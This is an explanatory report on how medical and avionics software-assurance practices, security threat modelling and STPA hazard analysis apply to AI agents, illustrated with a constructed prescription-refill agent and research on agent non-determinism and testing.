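# Applying Regulated-Software Assurance and Product Security to AI Agents

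## What do regulated software engineering and product security require?

Regulated software is software that must meet safety rules set by law, such as the programs in insulin pumps and flight control computers. Its makers have to state what the product must do, work out how it could hurt someone, keep evidence that it meets its requirements, control every change and monitor it after release. Product security is a related discipline that tries to prevent attackers from misusing a product, from the first design to the last patch. Both developed around programs that engineers write line by line and whose behaviour they can predict with enough effort.

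Makers now also build products around AI agents. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take a series of actions through tools, such as searching a database or submitting a form, to complete a task. It chooses its own actions and may choose different ones when given the same task twice. Whether an older practice still works for these products depends on what it establishes for ordinary software.

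### Eight steps, from the environment to the assurance case

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the traditional engineering of critical systems, such as autopilots, in eight steps that it calls simplified. Bloomfield and Rushby have both worked on the assurance of such systems for decades.

1. Engineers describe the environment: the airplane, its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the people and other systems that the autopilot works with.
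2. They write system requirements, which state the effects the system must have on that environment and leave open how it achieves them. In altitude-hold mode, the autopilot must keep the airplane within a certain band of altitude.
3. They analyse hazards, meaning circumstances that could lead to harm. The nose pitching down without a command is one.
4. They write safety requirements, which constrain the system's behaviour, set tolerable failure rates and demand layers of defence. In a civil aircraft, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.
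5. They validate the requirements, checking that these remove or reduce every hazard. A remedy can bring hazards of its own (a fire suppression system can fail too), so the engineers repeat the exercise until nothing new turns up.
6. They specify how the system will work. Anyone who notices a new danger at this stage reports it to the systems engineers, who may reopen step 5.
7. They build the system and verify that the specification and the implementation satisfy the safety requirements. Some of this checking can happen while the system runs.
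8. They assemble an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

Assurance starts with the environment because the hazards are there. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but never software on its own.

Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation shows that the requirements, and the system built to them, serve the real need safely. Suppose a requirement sets an infusion pump's rate at 50 millilitres an hour, and that rate would kill the patient. A pump that delivers exactly 50 passes verification, and only validation can catch the error. *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2024) describes how makers of medical software turn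 user needs into system requirements, then into high-level and low-level software requirements, and then into code. They verify the work at each level with reviews and tests, and validate it with acceptance tests and clinical trial reports.

In aviation, the problems have been in validation. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry uses fairly elementary methods, mainly code review, testing and static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it). They attribute all modern aircraft failures to step 5, sometimes combined with mistakes in steps 1 to 4 or in the organisations behind them. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airplanes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after an automatic system called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from one angle-of-attack sensor,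 which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Nobody had dealt properly with the likelihood and consequences of a fault in that single sensor, so testing the code more thoroughly against the same requirements would not have helped.

This is the judgment of two very experienced engineers, who give no count of accidents to support it. It also doesn't justify doing less verification. The record on verification is clean because the industry does this slow and expensive work and because its engineers understand how their code behaves.

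Traceability connects the eight steps in the documentation through recorded links from each hazard to its requirements, the design, the tests and their results. An auditor can start from the hazard "nose pitches down without a command" and follow the links to the test that covers it. Tracing backward is just as useful, because code that leads back to no requirement may do something nobody intended. Avionics engineers must justify such code or remove it.

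### How rigour scales with possible harm

These requirements apply more strictly to an autopilot than to a seat-back screen. The main standard for medical software is IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and for avionics it is DO-178C, an industry document from 2011. Under both, the maker grades software by the worst outcome its failure could cause. Class A is the least severe grade for medical software, but Level A is the most critical for avionics.

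| Standard | Grade | What a failure could cause |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | A | No injury, or no unacceptable risk after safeguards outside the software |
| IEC 62304 | B | Non-serious injury |
| IEC 62304 | C | Serious injury or death |
| DO-178C | E | No effect on the aircraft's operation |
| DO-178C | D | Slightly more work for the crew, or some inconvenience to occupants |
| DO-178C | C | Significantly thinner safety margins or more crew work, possibly injuries |
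| DO-178C | B | A crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants |
| DO-178C | A | Loss of the ability to continue safe flight and landing |

The grade determines how much work the maker must do. *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*, by Kaestner, who helped write the current medical standard, gives two examples. Only classes B and C require makers to verify individual software units, and only class C requires them to document the detailed design. For system testing, makers write down the inputs, expected outcomes and pass/fail criteria, so that the tests cover every software requirement. They may release a product with known bugs if they have judged those bugs harmless.

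Three rules of the medical software classification surprise newcomers. First, when choosing a class, the maker must assume that the probability of software failure is 1 because, as Kaestner concedes, the true probability is nearly impossible to estimate. The maker may still estimate how likely a failure is to cause harm. Second, the software's benefits do not lower its class. Third, only safeguards outside the software can lower its class, because the software could fail to apply its own.

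Avionics makers work to a list of objectives for each level. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to show that airborne software complies with the regulations. An applicant who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the assigned level and be ready to show the evidence. At level A, engineers also measure which parts of the code their tests have exercised. Unless they can explain a gap, it means that a test or requirement is missing or that the code should not be there. For the worst failures, the target can be a probability below one in a billion per hour of flight. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that applying everyday methods more diligently will not achieve such figures, and that critical systems need different methods of development and justification.

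IEC 62304 is voluntary in a similar sense. Kaestner notes that nearly all regulators expect makers to follow it, and that a maker who does not will have to explain why. The edition in force, the IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), treats maintenance as no less important than development, because many incidents in the field result from servicing and from bad updates. It does not cover validation of the finished device, even when the device is entirely software. A maker who complies with IEC 62304 therefore still has to validate the device, which is the step Bloomfield and Rushby found most prone to failure under other standards.

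A second edition of IEC 62304 has been in preparation for years but is still unpublished. The committee withdrew one draft around the start of 2022, and its next, in 2025, drew just under 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, expected a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), from IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to the life-science industry, still described the text as a draft when it was updated in October 2026.

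The main proposal is to replace the three classes with two levels of rigour. Level I roughly matches class A, and level II covers B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Software would qualify for level I only if it could not contribute to a hazardous situation. The standard would also widen from medical devices to all health software, including AI, but its coverage of AI would be limited. The draft scope in *Medical device software*, from the British national standards body BSI, excludes data quality and the validation of an AI system's "emergent characteristics or functionality", and IntuitionLabs reports that the guidance on AI is now in a non-binding annex. Makers will keep using classes A, B and C for the next few years.

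### Components from elsewhere

Medical device makers use software they did not write, such as operating systems, databases and code libraries. IEC 62304 calls this software "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) if it was not developed for use in a medical device. The definition that IntuitionLabs (2025) quotes also includes components without adequate development records. Under a note in the IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015), a maker cannot declare its whole medical software system to be SOUP.

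The maker cannot inspect how a SOUP component was developed, so it controls how the product depends on the component. Kaestner lists the duties this involves. The maker must write down what it expects of the component and what the component needs to run properly, then test it against both. It must consider in the risk analysis what happens if the component fails, and design the rest of the product so that such a failure does not compromise safety. After release, it must track the supplier's upgrades, patches and withdrawals of support.

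The FAA expects avionics makers who reuse older approved software to check its service history for safety-related difficulties, mandatory repair orders and open problem reports. It also expects them to plan a fix for any problem that could affect safety in the new aircraft. Even with a good service history, software developed to level 2 of DO-178A, a predecessor of DO-178C, can be used at today's levels B, C and D, but not at level A.

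A language model that a maker rents from an AI company fits the medical definition of SOUP fairly well. Its supplier offers it for many purposes and cannot know the environment in which each customer will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application is responsible for steps 1 to 5.

### Safety, security and the product security cycle

Bloomfield and Rushby follow the classical usage, in which safety concerns harm that the system does to its surroundings and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. (AI researchers often use "safety" for a much wider range of harms.) The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had a safety failure that involved no attack. Its software had a timing fault, and when an operator typed quickly it could fire a powerful beam without the proper target in place, which injured patients and killed some of them. A thief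 who copies a hospital's records breaches security but may injure nobody. An attacker who changes the dose on a pump breaches security and also makes the pump unsafe, and Bloomfield and Rushby quote the slogan of the UK's National Protective Security Authority, "if it's not secure it's not safe".

IEC 62304 contains little about security beyond requiring that the software requirements include security requirements. Kaestner recommends a companion standard, IEC 81001-5-1, which follows the same structure. Security work follows much the same cycle across industries.

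Product security starts with a threat model. The team lists what an attacker might want, who the attackers could be, and every point where data or commands enter the product, then works out what an attacker could do at each point. This resembles hazard analysis, but accidents happen by chance, while an attacker deliberately looks for a rare failure and then repeats it. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore little evidence that the product is secure. Because the possible attacks are endless, engineers of critical systems often define a "design basis threat", the worst attack that the product must withstand.

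Secure design then removes what an attacker could use. Under the best-known rule, least privilege, each part of the product gets only the permissions its job requires, so an attacker who captures one part gains little. Testers scan the product for known weaknesses, feed it large amounts of malformed input, and hire specialists to try to break in. If the specialists fail, this shows only that they did not get in with the time and tools they had.

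The maker also keeps an inventory, often called a software bill of materials, of every third-party component and its version. New flaws in common libraries come to light all the time, and the inventory lets the maker look up which of its products contain the faulty version instead of having to search for it.

The next step is vulnerability handling, in which the maker gives outsiders an address for reporting flaws, judges how serious each reported flaw is, prepares a fix, and agrees with the finder when to disclose the flaw, preferably after customers have the patch. Patches can also cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024, in which a faulty update from a security company disabled millions of Windows computers, as a reason to count the delivery of updates among a service's risks. In regulated products, the maker has to treat a patch like any other change,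 working out what it affects and verifying those parts again. Because this delays the fix and leaves customers exposed to attackers for longer, the maker has to decide in advance how to balance speed against the risk of a bad patch.

### The parts of an AI agent, and the refill agent

An agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. The prompts include standing instructions from the agent's maker. The tools are functions the model can call, and the permissions determine what those calls may read or change. Many agents also have a memory that carries information from one task to the next. Ordinary software connects these parts in a loop. It sends the model the instructions and the task, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and sends everything back to the model.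 A run is one complete attempt at a task, including every step and tool call.

An agent's configuration is the exact set of model version, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and settings that the maker tested, so rewording a single sentence in the prompt creates a new configuration. Bloomfield and Rushby count configuration management among the minimal conditions for trusting any system, because without it nobody knows what the evidence relates to.

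This report uses a constructed example throughout, the refill agent, which a clinic uses to handle patients' requests to renew prescriptions. The agent reads the patient's message, looks up the record, and either submits a renewal at the current dose or passes the case to a clinician. Its maker holds it to four written requirements. Suppose a patient writes that she has four blood pressure tablets left. The agent finds her record, reads her medication list and the notes from her last visit, finds no problem, and submits the renewal. If she had added that she has felt faint since last month, the agent should have passed the case to a clinician. Changing the dose is outside the agent's intended use, which is the maker's statement of what a product is for, who uses it and under what conditions.

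The agent can seriously harm a patient without physical contact, for example by renewing a blood thinner that a hospital stopped the week before. A maker that applies IEC 62304 must assume that such failures will happen. The agent then falls into class C unless something outside the software, such as a pharmacist who checks every renewal, makes the remaining risk acceptable. A filter built into the same product does not lower the class, however well it works. The agent's threat model would have to include patient messages as an entry point, because anyone who can write to the clinic can get text into the model's input.

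## Which assumptions of software testing fail for AI agents?

An ordinary software test gives a program a fixed input and compares the output with an expected one. If they match, the tester records that the program meets the requirement, and an auditor who repeats the test a year later should get the same result. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) identifies five assumptions behind this kind of testing that AI agents break, and calls them mismatches of determinacy, decomposition, specification, environment and time.

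The list is the paper's own synthesis of the literature, and it simplifies how testing works. Makers of regulated products never relied on all five assumptions, since they already start from the product's environment and plan for maintenance after release.

### The five mismatches

Testers normally expect a repeated test to give the same result, or a predictably equivalent one. An AI agent may not meet this expectation, a problem called the determinacy mismatch. Suppose the refill agent's maker writes a test in which a patient asks for more blood pressure tablets and the note from her last visit mentions fainting. In one run, the agent opens the note and refers the case to a clinician. In the next, with the same message and record, it reads only the medication list and submits the renewal. The test has passed once and failed once, and the maker can't tell from either result how often the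 agent will miss such a note.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation by running six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference had to come from the model. On a scale where 1 means all runs were identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to them scored 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Yagubyan concludes that tests should check the tool calls and ignore the wording of the final messages.

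Agents failed more often when the sequence of tools varied between runs. They succeeded in 90.2% of runs where the sequence was most stable, against 61.2% elsewhere. Variation in the arguments did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That is fair when one run searches for "Alice" and another for "alice", but in the refill agent an argument can be a drug or a dose, so its maker would still have to check those values exactly.

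The decomposition mismatch concerns engineers' practice of testing each component, then the connections between components, and treating the results together as evidence about the whole product. The clinic might have two patients named Maria Santos. The search tool correctly returns both, the record tool correctly opens the one the agent asks for, and the submission tool correctly sends the renewal. But the agent picks the first Maria without comparing dates of birth, so the wrong patient gets the drug even though every component test passes.

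Such failures are also hard to trace. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's Claude Research, in which a lead agent assigns searches to other agents and combines what they find. Users complained that it missed easy-to-find information. The developers could not tell whether the agents wrote poor queries, chose poor sources or had tools that failed until they added software to record the steps of production runs.

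The specification mismatch arises because somebody has to write down the expected result of each test. The refill agent's maker can write "never submit a dose other than the current one", and a simple program can check it. "Pass the case to a clinician when appropriate" is much harder to check. A patient who has fainted clearly qualifies, but clinicians may disagree about one who feels "a bit tired, probably the heat". Patients will also send messages that no one imagined when writing the tests. The maker therefore also needs a way to judge runs that have no agreed expected result. Vague instructions make agents less repeatable too. On the tasks that Yagubyan deliberately left vague, the consistency of arguments was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the others.

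An agent's specification also includes the plain-English descriptions that the model reads to choose a tool, though people don't usually think of them as part of a specification. Suppose the supplier of the record system starts to include discontinued drugs in the list that its tool describes as "medications". An interface test that checks only the data format still passes because the format hasn't changed, but the agent may now renew a drug that a hospital stopped. Mirto and colleagues warn that such descriptions act as contracts between components and can change silently.

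Testers usually build a stand-in for the environment, such as a fake record system with a few tidy patient charts. The environment mismatch is that a fixed set of test patients will not contain most of the situations that arise in a real clinic. For example, the pharmacy's system may time out just after the agent submits a renewal, and the agent, seeing no confirmation, may submit it again. Or a patient may paste in a question from her husband about his own tablets. This mismatch is the least new of the five, because engineers of vehicles and industrial machines have long tested software in a loop with its surroundings.

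The last assumption that fails is that results from testing before release stay valid until somebody changes the product. Suppose the refill agent has a memory, and in March a clinician lets a travelling patient renew early. The agent stores a note that early renewals are fine for travel, and in June it applies the note to a sedative that people sometimes misuse. Nobody has changed the code, and a test that starts with an empty memory would still pass. But memory is part of the configuration, so the agent at work in June is not the one the maker tested. Tools, clinic procedures and the supplier's model can change as well.

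Even deliberate updates are awkward when agents run for a long time. Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers had to keep old and new versions of Claude Research running side by side because an update could reach agents in the middle of a task.

Mirto and colleagues admit that several of these problems are old. Testers of concurrent and distributed software have long dealt with varying results. The researchers argue that three properties are new or worse in agents: an agent can take so many courses of action that nobody can list the acceptable ones, its components communicate partly in natural language, and its memory makes its behaviour depend on history.

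### Where the research is

The same paper contains a mapping study, which sorts and counts publications without judging their quality. Mirto and colleagues screened 4,767 records from January 2019 to March 2026, plus 49 candidates found in other ways, and kept 262. They assigned each paper to the one question it mainly addresses.

| Main question | Papers |
|---|---|
| Does the agent behave competently and consistently? | 105 |
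| Does it stay within safe limits? | 61 |
| Do several agents work together acceptably? | 47 |
| Can an outsider review the evidence? | 35 |
| Does the evidence stay valid over time? | 14 |

The refill agent's maker would therefore find plenty of benchmarks to borrow from but little guidance on when last year's test results stop being valid. It would also find few field studies, since 175 of the papers used simulated environments and only 54 used real ones.

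One reviewer selected all the papers, and nobody rechecked a sample of the rejected ones, so the error in the selection is unknown. A second reviewer independently classified the 262 selected papers and agreed on 226 of them, but this tests only the classification. The counts also depend on the choice of databases. Without the 110 papers found only in IEEE Xplore, an engineering database, the regulatory count drops from 35 to 6, the same as the count for validity over time. Validity over time comes last or joint last in every version of the count that the study tried except one. That version covers papers from before 2025 and splits safety into accidents and attacks, with 2 papers on attacks and 7 on validity over time. The finding that little has been published on validity over time looks solid, but it does not show that the few existing methods are poor.

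Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on engineering agents and found a similar imbalance between stages of development. Testing received the most contributions and requirements the fewest, and evidence from sustained operation was limited.

### Four problems that people call "non-determinism"

Engineers often say that agents are hard to test because they are non-deterministic. They may mean any of four things, which call for different remedies:

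- Identical runs differ. The agent gets the same message and the same record twice, and renews the prescription only once.
- Small changes of input matter. The agent renews when the patient writes "I need more tablets" and escalates when she writes "I'm running out of tablets".
- Nobody can inspect the design as code. The rule that decides between renewing and escalating is somewhere in billions of numbers inside the model, and no reviewer can read it there.
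- The surroundings change. The agent behaves differently in June because the clinic changed its record system in May.

Only the first of these is non-determinism in the strict sense. A program can be repeatable and still have the other three problems. A checksum program, for example, reduces a file to a short code used to detect errors. It always gives the same code for the same file, but changing one letter of the file gives a completely different code.

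Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured some of these effects separately on 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks came from a general assistant benchmark and a simulated airline service desk. To measure consistency, they ran each task five times without changing it. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

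They then reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details of the tool interfaces such as field names and date formats. Consistency was low across all models, including the newest. Most models handled failing tools and altered interfaces well, though real deployments will produce changes that these tests did not include. Rewording caused more trouble, and the latest models handled it only modestly better. This is a concern for the refill agent, because patients word the same request in different ways. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also distinguishes consistency from robustness, and recommends measuring the whole run instead of only its result.

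### Why output varies even at temperature zero

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same text every time, but in practice it usually doesn't.

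The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because it can't store enough digits of the larger number to include the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A model computes its probabilities from a huge number of such sums.

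*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the change in order from one request to the next to how busy the server is. A server groups incoming requests into batches, whose size depends on how many other requests it is handling. To save time, the low-level routines divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The paper rejects the common explanation that the many cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, because the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives identical results a thousand times running. Dividing the sums differently shifts the probabilities very slightly, and if two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. Every later token then follows from a different text.

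To see how often this happens, the company asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with answers of 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The company then replaced the routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

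Making a model's output repeatable slows it down. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first repeatable version and 42 seconds after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for running models, has since adopted the same remedy. A maker that rents its model over the internet cannot install repeatable software itself and depends on the supplier to offer it. According to Rabanser and colleagues, users cannot even set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

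A single different token can change what an agent does next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of agents repairing software. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

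Setting the temperature to zero can also make an agent solve fewer tasks. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, while another model showed no significant difference. A maker who chooses zero to make an agent look more deterministic should check whether it performs worse.

Repeatable inference is still useful for debugging. If the refill agent renews the wrong drug, an engineer can replay the failed run exactly, then change one line of the prompt and see how the change affects the result. To replay the run, the maker must have saved every tool result and the configuration. It must also use the same hardware and software versions, because differences in either can alter the model's numerical results, according to Thinking Machines Lab.

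But repeatability doesn't show how the agent will respond to a new message. With the new routines, "Queens" and "New York City" are still nearly tied, and the model just picks the same one each time. A slightly different question could change its answer. A maker that runs one test a thousand times in repeatable mode learns only how the agent responds to that one message.

Engineers could predict how older software would behave because they could read its code as well as repeat its runs. If the code has one branch for patients under 18 and another for everyone else, a tester can try 17 and 18 and reasonably infer what happens at 40. Nobody can find that branch in a language model, so testers need other grounds for conclusions about untested inputs, such as statistics from representative runs, or ordinary code outside the model that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model produces.

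### What carries over

Much of an agent is ordinary software, and conventional tests still work for that part. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 popular open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. They observe that many agent failures begin as ordinary bugs, such as a tool that misreads an argument or a setting that the program fails to save. Conventional tests catch these bugs, and 137 of the projects had such tests. Only 8 had tests for prompt injection (text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as instructions) or similar attacks. Developers seem to have adopted the familiar tests first, though these figures show only which tests exist, not how well they work.

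Mirto and colleagues would keep component tests, interface tests, hazard analysis, fault injection and change control, each within a limited scope. In fault injection, for example, testers deliberately give the agent a failed or malformed tool reply to see how it responds. Even together, these methods cannot show that whole runs will be acceptable. Regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work, need more adjustment. *AgentAssay* (2026) argues that a single pass or fail means little when results vary, and proposes comparing repeated runs statistically.

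| Practice | Does it transfer? | What it means for the refill agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests of tools | As it is | Check that the record tool returns the right patient's data |
| Interface tests | As it is | Check data formats and error codes between the agent and the pharmacy's system |
| Configuration management | As it is, for more items | Record prompts, model version, tool descriptions and memory along with the code |
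| Hazard analysis | With changes | Study sequences of actions as well as single tool calls |
| Fault injection | With changes | Make the pharmacy's system time out, then examine the rest of the run |
| Regression tests | With changes | Compare success rates before and after a change, over repeated runs |
| End-to-end system tests | With changes | Check tool calls, doses and escalations throughout the run |
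| Exact comparison of output text | Needs replacement | Check the actions taken, and judge messages by their meaning |
| Code review and coverage measurement of decision logic | Needs replacement for the model | Use statistical evidence and limits enforced outside the model |
| Release tests as lasting proof | Needs replacement | Monitor the agent in use and renew the evidence when conditions change |

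## How can requirements be written for an agent?

Nobody can specify in advance the right response to every message a clinic's patients might send. But the refill agent's maker can list the outcomes it must prevent, such as a patient taking a drug that harms her, and work out which of the agent's actions could lead to them. Each of these actions gives a checkable requirement, and the rest of the agent's behaviour stays unspecified. Two methods of hazard analysis help with this, one starting from the product's parts and the other from its actions.

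### Starting from the parts

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each component could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have, and how to detect or limit it. For the refill agent, one entry might cover a timeout in the record tool, which leaves the agent without a medication list, so it may rely on what the patient wrote. An error code in the log would show the timeout, and the agent would pass the case to a clinician whenever the list is missing.

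*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* extends FMEA to AI products. Its list of causes of failure includes organisational ones, such as unclear rules about who handles an escalated case and people trusting automated output too readily. For agents, it adds failures in planning and action.

FMEA works well for parts that break, but some accidents happen when nothing has broken. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because the software misread a signal from the jolt of the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had registered a real movement, and the software had followed its instructions. The refill agent's mix-up of the two patients named Maria Santos is a failure of this kind.

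*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, a 2026 study of 385 faults from 40 widely used software repositories, suggests that agents often have this problem. It found that failures rarely stayed within one component. The faults come from developers' issue reports and fixes, so they show how agent software breaks but don't measure how often it harms anyone. They are still a good reason to analyse an agent as a whole as well as part by part.

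### STPA, step by step

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). As Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*, STPA is based on the premise that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components as well as from component failures. The analyst models a product as a set of controllers, which issue commands (called control actions) and receive feedback about their effects. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that could lead to harm in some situation.

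*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to controllers that learn by trial and error. It describes STPA as a worst-case analysis, in which the analyst asks whether an action could lead to harm without estimating how likely that is. This suits language models, because nobody knows their failure probabilities at the start. *RL-STPA* divides the work into five steps.

**Losses and hazards.** The refill agent's maker wants to prevent two losses: injury to a patient and the exposure of private information. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) suggests finding losses by listing everyone the agent affects, asking what each values, and turning each value into its opposite. For example, the user of a calendar agent that reschedules meetings values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The other people invited value prompt notice, so late notice is also a loss.

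A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines it. The refill agent has at least four:

- H1: A pharmacy holds a renewal for a medicine that could harm the patient.
- H2: A patient with danger symptoms is waiting and no clinician knows.
- H3: Someone with no right to a patient's data has it.
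- H4: A patient has run out of a medicine she needs.

A pharmacist might notice the mistake in H1, but a worst-case analysis assumes that the pharmacist is busy and doesn't.

In the control structure, clinicians supervise the agent, and the agent acts on prescriptions through its tools. Its feedback consists of the patient's message, the record and the tools' outputs. Its two main control actions are submitting a renewal and passing a case to a clinician. Any tool call can also carry data to wherever the tool sends it.

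**Unsafe control actions.** *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe, and the analyst checks every action against each one.

| | Submitting a renewal | Passing a case to a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not do it | The patient needs the medicine and runs out (H4) | The message reports a danger symptom (H2) |
| The agent does it | The medicine is not on the patient's active list (H1) | Routine cases flood the clinicians, who overlook an urgent one (H2) |
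| Wrong time or order | The agent has not yet checked allergies and interactions (H1) | The patient has already waited all weekend (H2) |
| Stops too soon or goes on too long | Does not apply to a single submission | Does not apply |

The last row is for actions that take time, such as braking. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives each entry a fixed form that names the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. One example is "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving", with a reference to the hazard. The context matters most, since shifting to park is safe in a stationary car.

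**Loss scenarios.** Next the analyst asks why the agent would do such a thing. It might submit an unlisted medicine because the patient pasted in a question about her husband's tablets, or because the agent opened the other Maria's record. The analyst also looks for harm that occurs when the agent behaves correctly. Suppose a hospital stopped a patient's blood thinner last week, but the clinic's list still includes it. An agent that renews only listed medicines would renew this one. To prevent this, the clinic could be required to update its list within a day of receiving a discharge letter.

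**Requirements.** Finally, the analyst inverts each unsafe action into a rule of the form "the agent shall" or "the agent shall not". The refill agent's maker writes four:

- R1: The agent shall never submit a medicine that is not on the patient's active list.
- R2: The agent shall check allergies and interactions before every submission.
- R3: The agent shall miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages that report danger symptoms.
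- R4: The agent shall send no patient data outside the clinic.

These rules don't cover the whole table. An agent that passed every case to a clinician would satisfy all four rules, but it would be useless, and clinicians might miss the urgent cases among the routine ones. The maker therefore also needs a target for how many routine requests the agent completes.

If a maker has a language model do the analysis, the output is better treated as a draft for an engineer to check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found hazards in it. For example, the tool could email a report while validation errors were unresolved, and a tampered product description could steer its conclusions.

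### Exact and statistical requirements

The four requirements differ in kind, and so does the evidence that each one needs.

| Requirement | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Forbidden action | Exactly: compare each submitted drug code with the list |
| R2 | Order of actions | Exactly: read the order of the tool calls in the log |
| R3 | Failure rate | Statistically: count misses over many messages that clinicians have labelled |
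| R4 | Flow of information | Exactly for where each tool call sends data, statistically for whether a text contains patient data |

"Exactly" here means that a program can determine from any finished run whether the agent broke the rule. The agent may still break the rule, although code outside the model can block a submission that would violate R1 or R2.

R3 has no such program, because somebody has to judge whether "a bit tired, probably the heat" reports a danger symptom. Clinicians must first define the danger symptoms for each drug, such as fainting for blood pressure tablets or black stools for blood thinners. The rate applies only to messages that report such a symptom. If the maker counted misses as a share of all messages, an agent could miss every danger symptom and still pass, as long as few messages reported one.

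No amount of testing could show that an agent will never miss a message with danger symptoms. The maker therefore has to choose a tolerable miss rate, as engineers of critical systems do in their safety requirements, and the right rate depends on how many messages the agent will handle. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an agent at a clinic that receives 400 such messages a year would miss about one every two and a half years. Across 1,000 such clinics, it would miss about 400 a year. The maker needs clinicians to judge whether that is acceptable. How many test messages it takes to demonstrate the rate is a separate statistical question.

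Read literally, R4 would stop the agent from working, because a renewal goes to a pharmacy, which is outside the clinic. If the maker rents its language model over the internet, every message and record also goes to the model's supplier. So the maker has to list the approved recipients, such as the pharmacy that fills the prescription and a supplier under contract to protect the data, and treat everyone else as "outside". R2 also conflicts with R4 if the interaction checker is a public website, because each check sends a list of the patient's medicines to an unapproved recipient.

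Once the list exists, a program can compare it with the destination of every tool call. Recognising patient data in free text is much less certain, because a sentence can identify someone without naming them. Attackers will look for such leaks, so R4 needs security measures as well as tests.

### R2 in temporal logic

Engineers often write requirements about order in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change from step to step. Abdulkhaleq, in a doctoral dissertation on STPA, developed a way to turn the unsafe scenarios it finds into this notation and to generate test cases from the results. For each medicine m, R2 becomes:

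(¬submit(m) U clear(m)) ∨ G ¬submit(m)

- submit(m) is true at the step where the agent submits a renewal of m.
- clear(m) is true at the step where the allergy and interaction check on m, for this patient, comes back without a problem.
- ¬ means "not".
- U means "until". What stands on its left must hold at every step until what stands on its right becomes true, which must happen at some point.
- ∨ means "or".
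- G means "globally", that is, at every step.

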